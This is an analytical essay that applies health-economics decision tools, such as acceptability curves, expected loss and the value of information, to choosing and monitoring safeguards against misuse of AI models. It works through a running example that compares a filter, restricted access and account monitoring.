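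| Price per unit of risk removed | Most likely to be best | Highest expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Below $26,316 | Nothing (100%) | Nothing |
| $26,316 to $33,784 | Filter (60%) | Nothing |
| $33,784 to $172,414 | Filter (60%) | Filter |
| Above $172,414 | Filter (60%) | Restricted access |

At $200,000 per unit, if the developer may buy only one safeguard, restricted access has an expected net benefit of $10.0 million and the filter $9.84 million. The filter is still more likely to be best, but its expected net benefit is lower because it falls $5.2 million short of restricted access in the skilled-heavy case and exceeds it by only $3.2 million in the novice-heavy one.

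A price of $200,000 per unit means spending $2 to avoid $1 of expected harm. Some safety regimes require this, though it looks irrational for a company considering only its own accounts. British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal took this to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A regulator who applied that test to AI safeguards, and read "grossly" as more than double, would require restricted access instead of the filter, while a developer willing to spend only $1 to avoid $1 of expected harm would buy the filter on the same evidence.

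The price axis can also represent the amount of harm, because net benefit depends on the price multiplied by the units removed. Tripling the expected harm therefore has the same effect on the ranking as tripling the price. At $100,000 per unit, the filter has the highest expected net benefit if misuse would cause between $3.4 million and $17.2 million of harm a year. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, whereas the expected harm in SaferAI's ransomware scenario was uncertain by a factor of about 160.

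### How the probability misleads

Acceptability curves are now standard in health economics. OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019) notes that they are included in the methods guidelines of NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the English health service. Most critics of the curves are also health economists.

One complaint is that an option's probability of being best depends on what else is on the list. Suppose two suppliers offer almost identical filters. Each wins about half of the novice-heavy rounds, so each has a 30% probability of being best. Restricted access still has 40% and now appears to lead, though no safeguard has changed.

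The curve becomes unreadable when many options are compared. Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, tried nine kinds of graph on three published studies, the largest of which compared 108 ways of monitoring lung cancer patients. Many of those options were almost equally good, so none had much chance of coming first, and their curves overlapped near zero. In a study of 37 breast cancer screening schedules, one schedule on the frontier had less than a 20% chance of being best. A filter with adjustable strictness would produce the same effect, since each setting the analyst adds lowers the chance that similar settings come first. Wolff and colleagues suggest counting an option as a winner if its net benefit is within, say, 0.05% of the highest, but they admit that the cut-off is arbitrary.

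The probability also doesn't reflect the size of the loss. If both safeguards cost a hundredth as much and removed a hundredth as much harm, the curve would be identical, but a wrong choice at $100,000 per unit would cost $21,000 instead of $2.1 million. Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007), in *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis*, argue that the curve can be the same in such very different situations and is ambiguous to anyone who dislikes risk. They would report an interval for net benefit, which shows the size of the benefit separately from the precision of the estimate.

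Ignoring losses can put the best purchase at the bottom of the list. Barton, Briggs and Fenwick, in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions*, show that the option with the highest expected net benefit may never be the one most likely to be best. The running example contains an extreme version. Let the developer buy both safeguards, at a price of $150,000 per unit:

| Option | Net benefit, novice-heavy | Net benefit, skilled-heavy | Expected at q = 0.4 | Probability of best |
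|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $9.40 million | $3.10 million | $6.88 million | 60% |
| Restricted access | $6.75 million | $6.75 million | $6.75 million | 40% |
| Both | $8.74 million | $6.54 million | $7.86 million | 0% |

Buying both safeguards is a close second in each case, yet it beats either one alone by about $1 million on average. Barton and colleagues conclude that analysts should use the curve to show uncertainty and never to choose an option.

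Thin evidence can instead raise an option's probability of being best. This problem arises in network meta-analysis, which ranks many treatments by combining trials that each compare a few of them. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking treatments by probability of being best alone, because it can favour those with little evidence. Suppose an established safeguard is known to remove 70 units, and three new ones at the same cost are each estimated to remove 65, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20. Each new safeguard has a 26% probability of being best, compared with 21% for the established one. But each new safeguard also has a 31% probability of being worst, compared with 6% for the established one. In a milder case from *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments*, one clot-dissolving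 drug has a 51.7% probability of being the most effective in its group, although its advantage over the next two is unlikely to matter to patients.

Finally, the probability of being best depends on every modelling choice. If the novice, skilled-attacker and switching accounts of misuse have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and buying nothing is an option, the filter has a 50% probability of being best at $100,000 per unit. Changing the weights to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 lowers that to 10%. Drawing a shared baseline separately for each safeguard also changes the probability, and in the earlier example it turned a correct 83% into 57%.

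Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs add that an analyst may read the curve as the probability that an option is cost-effective only if she has assigned probabilities to the unknown quantities, which requires a prior. In a drug trial, the patients' results usually outweigh that prior. No such trial exists for the attacker mix. The 60% in the example is 1 − q, so it reflects the developer's own opinion of q, and the developer can fairly report the figure if it says this.

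### The chance of every place

Epstein (2019), in *Beyond the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*, observes that when there are more than two options, the probability of ranking first for net benefit gives only partial information, and considers showing the probability of every rank. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis call these probabilities rank acceptability indices. They come from stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a family of methods described in *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) for cases where the data or the weights on the criteria are uncertain. The analyst samples many combinations of data and weights, ranks the options under each, and records how often each option takes each place. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies these methods to rankings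 of countries by AI development.

For the four possible purchases in the example, at $100,000 per unit and q = 0.4, the indices are:

| Option | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Both | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Restricted access | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 2.2 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |

An option's expected rank is its average place, weighted by the probabilities. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes it as one way to turn the table into a single order. Another is the maximum acceptability ranking, which gives each option a different place so that the average probability of the assigned places is as high as possible. Here both methods produce the order in the table. Expected rank also corrects the ranking in the example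 of the three new safeguards by putting the established one first, with an average place of 2.2 compared with 2.6 for each new one.

The table shows at a glance that buying both is the safe second choice. But it leaves out the dollar amounts, so its entries are unchanged at $150,000 per unit, even though buying both now has the highest expected net benefit. For this reason, Wolff and colleagues found rank plots less informative than plots of net benefit.

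The pairwise winning index, which *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) defines alongside the rank indices, is the share of rounds in which one option beats another. It avoids the problem of long lists, since the filter beats restricted access in 60% of rounds whether the list has two options or two hundred.

### A reporting form for safeguards

Since each of these figures leaves something out, a developer should report several together. *Network meta-analysis explained* recommends that researchers show rankings next to the estimated effects. The form below does this for the running example, in which the developer may buy at most one safeguard.

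| Entry | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Options and costs | Filter, $2 million a year; restricted access, $3 million; nothing |
| Price and rule | $100,000 per unit; highest expected net benefit |
| Ranking in the novice-heavy case | Filter (76 units, $5.6 million net), restricted access (65 units, $3.5 million), nothing |
| Ranking in the skilled-heavy case | Restricted access (65 units, $3.5 million net), filter (34 units, $1.4 million), nothing |
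| Break-even values | Restricted access overtakes the filter if q is above 0.5 or the price is above $172,414 |
| Probability of best | Filter 60%, restricted access 40%, nothing 0%, all from q = 0.4 |
| Expected loss if wrong | $0.84 million a year for the filter, $1.26 million for restricted access |
| Inputs shared by all options | Harm without safeguards, $10 million a year; the filter stays first from $3.4 million to $17.2 million |

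The rankings by case come first because they don't depend on q. They also list units and costs separately, so a regulator who values a unit at $30,000 can recalculate the order.

An option's expected loss is its regret averaged over all rounds. The filter's regret is $2.1 million in 40% of rounds and zero in the rest, so its expected loss is $0.84 million. This is the smallest expected loss of any option, so it is also the most that learning the true case before choosing could be worth. Wolff and colleagues found that expected-loss curves stayed legible even with 108 options, and they recommend showing expected loss and probability of best in one chart. If the parties agree only that q lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the developer should report ranges of 30% to 70% for the filter's probability of best and $0.63 million to $1.47 million for its expected loss. Restricted access has the same two ranges,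 which is more informative than the 60% was.

The last entry is the easiest to forget, because shared inputs cancel out of a ranking by cost per unit. But the developer should buy nothing if the harm without safeguards is $3 million a year, or if it is $10 million but two-thirds of what either safeguard blocks comes back through other tools. Listing these inputs once, with the range over which the developer's choice holds, also makes it harder for another team to compare its own safeguard using a different figure for the same attackers.

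## Should one buy less risk or less uncertainty?

A developer with another $1 million to spend on safety can use it to block more misuse or to learn more about who is misusing its model. A ranking by cost per unit of risk removed counts only the benefit of blocking. Evidence prevents no harm by itself, but it can lead the developer to a better safeguard next year, and the developer can calculate the value of that improvement.

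### The price of knowing the attacker mix

The value of information is the difference between how well a decision-maker expects to do after learning something and how well she expects to do by choosing now. Its upper limit is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the gain from learning every uncertain input exactly:

EVPI = E[max over options a of NB(a, θ)] − max over options a of E[NB(a, θ)]

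Here NB is net benefit, θ stands for the uncertain inputs, and E is the average over their possible values. The first term describes someone who learns θ before picking the best option, while the second describes someone who has to pick one option without knowing θ.

In the running example, the only uncertain input is which case is true. At q = 0.4, the best choice without more evidence is the filter, with an expected net benefit of $3.92 million a year. A developer who knew the case would buy the filter in the novice-heavy case, for a net benefit of $5.6 million, and restricted access in the skilled-heavy case, for $3.5 million. That averages 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 3.5 = $4.76 million, so perfect knowledge is worth $0.84 million a year. This equals the filter's expected loss, a 0.4 chance of falling $2.1 million short of restricted access.

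If q were 0.05, perfect knowledge would be worth 0.05 × $2.1 million, or $0.105 million. Its value is highest, at $1.05 million, when q = 0.5 and the two safeguards tie.

Real studies leave some uncertainty behind. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define the expected value of sample information (EVSI) as the expected benefit from collecting a specific dataset. If D is the result of the study:

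EVSI = E over D of [max over a of E(NB(a) | D)] − max over a of E[NB(a)]

A study is worth paying for if its EVSI exceeds its cost. EVSI is never negative, since the developer can ignore the result, and it never exceeds EVPI, so an analyst can reject any study that costs more than EVPI without estimating its EVSI. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies this test to an operation for complex swellings of the aorta, which no randomised trial had examined. Few patients need the operation, so perfect information would be worth only about £11 million across all of them, too little to justify a large, long trial. But most of the uncertainty concerned deaths around the time of surgery, so a small trial with short follow-up might be enough.

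### A safeguard that ranks last

Suppose the running example also includes account monitoring, in which staff search the logs for signs of misuse and investigate what they find. Monitoring costs $1 million a year and removes 5 units of risk on top of whatever the other safeguards stop. At $200,000 per unit, it ranks last, and its net benefit is −$0.5 million a year.

The investigators also learn about the attackers. After a year they report which of the two cases is true, and they are right 90% of the time in both. By Bayes' rule, a report of the skilled-heavy case raises its probability from 0.4 to:

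(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.857

A report of the skilled-heavy case raises that case's probability to 0.857. The filter's expected net benefit is then 5.6 − 4.2 × 0.857 = $2.0 million a year, so the developer should switch to restricted access, which is worth $3.5 million. A report of the novice-heavy case lowers the probability of the skilled-heavy case to 0.04 / 0.58 = 0.069, and the filter is then worth $5.31 million. The two reports have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58, so the developer expects 0.42 × 3.5 + 0.58 × 5.31 = $4.55 million a year, which is $0.63 million more than without the report.

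A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The developer gains $2.1 million when the report prompts a correct switch (probability 0.36) and loses $2.1 million when it prompts a mistaken one (probability 0.06), so the report is worth 2.1 × (0.36 − 0.06) = $0.63 million. At 70% accuracy, it is worth 2.1 × (0.28 − 0.18) = $0.21 million.

| q | Perfect knowledge | Report with 90% accuracy | Report with 70% accuracy |
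|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.105 million | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | $0.63 million | $0.42 million | 0 |
| 0.4 | $0.84 million | $0.63 million | $0.21 million |
| 0.5 | $1.05 million | $0.84 million | $0.42 million |
| 0.7 | $0.63 million | $0.42 million | 0 |

The zeros are cases where the developer would buy the same safeguard whatever the investigators reported. At q = 0.05, even a 90% accurate report of the skilled-heavy case raises that case's probability to only 32%, at which the filter is still the better purchase.

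The figures in the table are for each later year in which the developer can use the finding. At q = 0.4 and 90% accuracy, one later year covers the $0.5 million net cost of monitoring. At 70% accuracy, it takes three years. If the filter already stopped everything that monitoring would, the net cost would be the full $1 million, and covering it would take two years even at 90% accuracy.

The $1 million would exactly cover an upgrade from the filter to restricted access, which at q = 0.4 would remove an expected 5.8 more units. Monitoring removes 5 units and also produces the report, so it is a better use of the money than the upgrade, even though it ranks last.

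Three incidents are enough for about 90% accuracy, provided they are typical and equally harmful. In the skilled-heavy case, skilled attackers are behind 80% of incidents, so the chance that they are behind at least two out of three is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. One incident gives 80% accuracy and a value of $0.42 million a year, while five give 94% and $0.72 million. The fourth and fifth incidents together add about $0.10 million, less than a quarter of the value of the first.

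Monitoring can also help resolve a disagreement over which safeguard to choose. A developer with q = 0.35 wants the filter and a regulator with q = 0.6 wants restricted access, but a 90% accurate monitoring report is worth $0.525 million a year to the developer and $0.63 million to the regulator. Each would pay for the monitoring even if it could use the report for only one year afterward, and each expects the report to support its own choice more often than not.

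### Choosing now and learning alongside

In a conventional statistical test, researchers keep the current practice until the evidence against it is strong. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) rejected this approach for choosing between treatments. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* summarises his reasoning. A decision-maker has to choose one of the options, so she should choose the one with the higher average net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant and regardless of which option is current practice.

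At q = 0.4, the filter is better than restricted access by an average of $0.42 million a year, but it has a 40% chance of being the worse purchase. A developer that already restricted access and required 95% confidence before switching would keep restricted access and lose that average gain each year. With the same evidence, a developer that already had the filter would keep it.

The uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for research. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out seven questions for a health service considering a new treatment. The first is whether the treatment is expected to be cost-effective. Later ones include whether more research seems worthwhile, whether researchers could still do it once doctors were using the treatment, and whether approval would commit money that can't be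 recovered. Depending on the answers, the service approves the treatment, rejects it, approves it while research continues, or offers it only to patients in a study.

In the running example, those last two options are installing the filter while monitoring, and monitoring for a year before choosing a safeguard. The table gives expected net benefit in millions of dollars at q = 0.4 and 90% accuracy, with one year of monitoring and no discounting.

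| Plan | First year | Each later year | Total with one later year | Total with five later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, no monitoring | 3.92 | 3.92 | 7.84 | 23.52 |
| Filter now, monitoring alongside | 3.42 | 4.55 | 7.97 | 26.17 |
| Monitoring first, then choose | −0.50 | 4.55 | 4.05 | 22.25 |

Waiting produces the same report as monitoring alongside the filter, but costs $3.92 million more because the misuse the filter would have stopped continues for a year.

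Waiting is better only if installing the filter would make the evidence less useful or harder to get, or commit money the developer can't recover. Rothery et al. (2017) describe the first problem for medical devices. Adopting a device early can make further evidence harder to obtain, but if it is rejected, nobody learns from its use. Suppose the filter changed attackers' behaviour so much that monitoring became useless. Waiting would then cost the $3.92 million plus the $0.5 million net cost of monitoring, and gain $0.63 million in each later year, so it would take eight later years to pay off.

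Commitments reduce the value of monitoring more. Suppose the supplier requires $6 million in advance for three years of the filter, and after a year the investigators report the skilled-heavy case. Keeping the filter now costs nothing more and removes $3.4 million of harm a year, while switching would bring a net benefit of $3.5 million. Even if the report is certainly right, the developer gains almost nothing by switching, so the evidence has almost no value. Over three years, the filter and monitoring with a free switch are worth $12.52 million, and the prepaid filter alone is worth $11.76 million. A developer that plans to monitor should therefore pay up to $760,000 extra for the right to cancel.

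Claxton and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for health services. A treatment must be cost-effective on average to be approved, but it can be right to offer even a cost-effective treatment only within research if approval would involve large costs that can't be recovered.

Claxton and colleagues point out that a study may be of little use if the price is about to fall. If the filter's annual cost fell from $2 million to about $84,000, the same proportion by which the computing cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell between generations, the filter would be only $0.18 million worse than restricted access in the skilled-heavy case. Perfect knowledge of the mix would then be worth about $74,000 a year instead of $840,000.

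A practical objection to adopting a safeguard while research on it continues is that the research may never be done. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs*, found that NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers do the research they had promised, because withdrawing a treatment from patients over a missing study was neither ethical nor believable. A regulator that accepts a filter on condition that the developer monitors its accounts could face the same difficulty, since removing the filter would harm the public. The regulator would probably do better to set a fine in advance for missing reports.

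### Larger stakes and shared answers

The case for spending on evidence is strongest when the harm is large. Suppose misuse would cause $100 million of harm a year instead of $10 million, with safeguard costs unchanged. At q = 0.4 the best choice is restricted access, worth $62 million a year, but in the novice-heavy case the filter would be worth $12 million more. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.6 × $12 million, or $7.2 million a year, and the 90% accurate report is worth $5.28 million. The report is worth more than five times the cost of monitoring, but waiting is also much more expensive, because a year without restricted access loses $62 million.

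Evidence is also worth more when several people can use it. If five developers of the same size face the same attackers and the same choice, even the 70% accurate report is worth 5 × $0.21 million, or $1.05 million a year. A developer counting only one later year of benefits would not pay a net cost of $0.5 million to gain $0.21 million, but a regulator counting the benefits to all five would. The attackers may differ between companies, though, which would make the report less accurate for the four that didn't do the monitoring.

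The case against paying for evidence is strongest when no result could change anyone's decision. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of an invented company deciding whether to test AI systems that handle refunds. One system would issue refunds after a person approves each one, and a $140,000 trial of it appears to produce information worth $335,104. But the calculation behind that figure left out the company's own risk rules, which forbid the planned expansion whatever the result.

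The same can happen with safeguards. If a regulator already requires restricted access, a report on the attacker mix is worth nothing to a developer that has to comply, although the formula still gives it a value of $0.63 million. The report might be worth something to the regulator, who could change the requirement.

In Srivastava's other example, a $200,000 live trial of an AI that issues refunds by itself could yield information worth at most $88,629, so no design of the trial would be worth its cost. Srivastava recommends a $15,000 run in which the system makes decisions that nobody carries out. This would produce no evidence about the system's financial value, but it would measure the error rate, which the company needs to know before it can allow a live trial. Srivastava doesn't estimate what that measurement is worth, so the recommendation rests on judgement.

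### Which doubts are worth resolving

When choosing a safeguard, it can be a mistake to start with whatever makes the estimate of total risk most uncertain, though a developer might reasonably do so. An index like Borgonovo's identifies that source of uncertainty.

Suppose the developer thinks misuse is equally likely to cause $5 million or $15 million of harm a year, and the attacker mix is uncertain as before. All of the uncertainty about total harm comes from the base rate, because the mix only divides the total between two groups. But the filter has the highest expected net benefit at either level of harm, so learning the base rate is worth nothing. Learning the mix is still worth $0.84 million, and learning both is worth no more than that.

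*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists three things that determine the value of learning about an input: how uncertain the input is, how strongly it affects the difference in net benefit between the options, and how uncertain the decision is. The base rate in this example is very uncertain and affects both safeguards, but it doesn't make the choice between them uncertain.

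Learning the base rate is worth more when the range of possible harm is wide enough. If the harm were equally likely to be $1 million or $19 million, learning the base rate would be worth $0.755 million, mostly because a developer who found that the harm was only $1 million would buy nothing. The base rate may therefore be worth investigating for a developer who is unsure whether to buy any safeguard, but it is worth little to one who has decided to buy and only has to choose which.

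When research aims to estimate a quantity, Jackson and colleagues measure the value of information by how much it reduces the variance of the estimate, but when it aims to inform a choice, they measure that value in net benefit. So a company that publishes a figure for total risk has a reason to study the base rate that doesn't apply to a company choosing a filter.

An analyst can value each doubt separately by calculating the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the gain from learning one input exactly while the others stay uncertain. Suppose the three accounts of misuse have weights of 0.5 (novice), 0.3 (skilled attacker) and 0.2 (switching), and the developer can also buy nothing. The filter then has the highest expected net benefit. Learning only whether the skilled-attacker account is true is worth 0.3 × $2.1 million, or $0.63 million a year, because the developer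 would restrict access instead if it were. Learning only whether the switching account is true is worth 0.2 × $0.92 million, or about $0.18 million a year, because the developer would buy nothing if it were. Resolving the doubt about skilled attackers is therefore worth more than three times as much, although a developer who wrongly dismisses the switching account buys a safeguard that isn't worth having.

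*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters* also warns that EVPI covers only the uncertainty the analyst has described. If the analyst leaves out the switching account, the calculated value of investigating it is zero. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. EVPI may therefore set too low a ceiling on the value of research, and a developer shouldn't use it to turn down cheap exploratory work.

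Safety cases raise the same problem of which doubts to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system couldn't help with cyberattacks. That part has seven components, and 95% confidence in all of them together requires about 99.3% confidence in each. The paper proposes ranking doubts by how much each could reduce confidence or break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve.

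That order is close to ranking by value of information per dollar, but Barrett and colleagues aim for confidence in a claim. Raising confidence has no value for the release decision if the developer would release the system either way, so a doubt that could stop a release deserves attention before a larger one that couldn't.

### What a developer learns from each safeguard

Most real safeguards remove some risk and produce some evidence, in very different proportions.

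| Safeguard | Does it remove risk? | What the developer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Yes | How many requests they block, and on what subjects | Attempts that get through, and where blocked attackers go |
| Account monitoring | Some, by closing accounts | Who the attackers are and how they work | Attackers who pass for honest customers |
| Bounties for jailbreaks | Only once the developer fixes the flaw | How hard the safeguards are to bypass | How many real attackers there are, and how skilled |
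| Vetted or staged access | Yes | How approved customers use the model | What refused applicants would have done |
| Planted test attacks | No | What share of the planted attacks the safeguards stop | Everything about real attackers |

The question can't be answered from any single row in the running example. Bounties and test attacks produce evidence about bypass probabilities. Evidence about the attacker mix comes only from records of real misuse, which classifiers and monitoring produce. To measure substitution, a developer would have to compare its banned accounts with other companies' records, which it can't do alone.

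Staged access is the most direct way to combine protection with gathering evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. This resembles offering a treatment only to patients in a study, except that the delay harms different people. Delaying a safeguard gives attackers another year without it, while delaying a dangerous function deprives honest users of it for a year, including, in cybersecurity, some who defend systems against attack. Delaying the function also keeps the choice reversible, since a company can widen access later but can't undo what attackers have already done with it.

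Evidence from a small group may not hold for a large one. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, a company's reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they check. At 300 refunds a day they check them all and stop 85% of the unsafe ones. At the 1,644 a day the company hopes for, they can check only some and stop 31%. A vetting scheme that works for a hundred customers could fail for ten thousand in the same way, because the reviewers would have less time for each application. Srivastava would count a test only for the volume and level of supervision at which the company ran it. The company may extend the result to a larger volume, up to a set limit, if it has stated and tested a reason, but never to weaker supervision.

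### Biased, ageing and missing evidence

The monitoring report in the example is 90% accurate because the incidents behind it are typical. In practice, the misuse developers detect is not typical, because skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection.

The filter's own records can mislead an analyst about who causes the harm. Suppose every attempt carries the same expected harm, and restricted access has the higher net benefit only when skilled attackers cause more than half of the total. In the skilled-heavy case, they cause 80% of the harm. But the filter blocks 18 units of novice harm and 16 units of skilled harm, so skilled attackers account for only 47% of what it blocks. An analyst who took the log of blocked requests at face value would wrongly keep the filter. In the novice-heavy case, 8 units of novice harm and 16 units of skilled harm get past the filter. An analyst who looked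 only at successful attacks would think that skilled attackers caused two-thirds of the harm, and would wrongly restrict access. Collecting more records of either kind would only make the analyst more confident in the mistake.

She could correct the log of blocked requests by dividing each group's total by the share of its attempts that the filter stops. This gives the correct totals, 18 / 0.9 = 20 units for novices and 16 / 0.2 = 80 for skilled attackers. But the correction needs an accurate bypass probability for skilled attackers, who are the hardest to imitate in a test. If the filter stopped only 10% of their attempts and she assumed 20%, she would estimate their share of the total at 67% instead of 80%.

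Findings also go out of date as attackers learn and new tools appear, and a novice-heavy world can become a skilled-heavy one. If there is a 10% chance each year that the mix switches from one case to the other, the value of a 90% accurate report falls by a fifth every year, from $0.63 million to $0.50 million and then $0.40 million. Its total value can never exceed $3.15 million, however long the developer keeps choosing safeguards. Waiting a year for the report costs $4.42 million more than buying the filter unmonitored, so waiting could never pay off. Evidence that arrives late is worth less for the same reason, and a developer that promises to act within a month of discovering a problem, as the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does, needs monitoring that reports more than once a year.

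The rarest harms may not occur at all during a test. If n independent trials produce no events, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural log of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n when n is large. Srivastava applies this calculation to planted attacks. If a safeguard catches all of 29, the company can be 95% confident that it stops at least 90% of such attacks. If it catches all of 59, the figure is at least 95%. A company can plant 59 attacks in a week, but waiting for real ones takes longer. If 1% of actions are unsafe, it needs 7,211 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe attempts.

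For catastrophes, each year counts as one trial. Ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual probability as high as 26%. To show that the probability is below 1%, the developer would need 299 years without one, or ten years of records from thirty companies that all faced the same risk. Yet in the running example, a 1% annual chance of $500 million in damage makes up half the expected harm, so a rate too low to measure this way can still strongly affect the choice.

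Bayesian reasoning doesn't make it much easier to learn the probability of a rare catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens. Suppose a developer thinks the annual probability is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, and would buy an expensive safeguard unless the chance of the higher figure fell below 25%. After ten years without a catastrophe, that chance is still 48%. It would take about 120 such years to fall below 25%, so monitoring for the catastrophe itself has no value for this choice within anyone's career.

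The developer can instead gather much cheaper evidence about the steps that lead up to a catastrophe, for example by measuring how often planted attacks get past the safeguards. In another of Srivastava's invented scenarios, perfect knowledge of the share of unsafe attempts that a control stops is worth $1.14 million, and a test with 59 planted attacks is worth $364,648. These tests don't measure how many real attackers there are or how they will change their methods once they meet the control, so the developer has to rely on estimates of those inputs that it can't check, however much it spends on testing.
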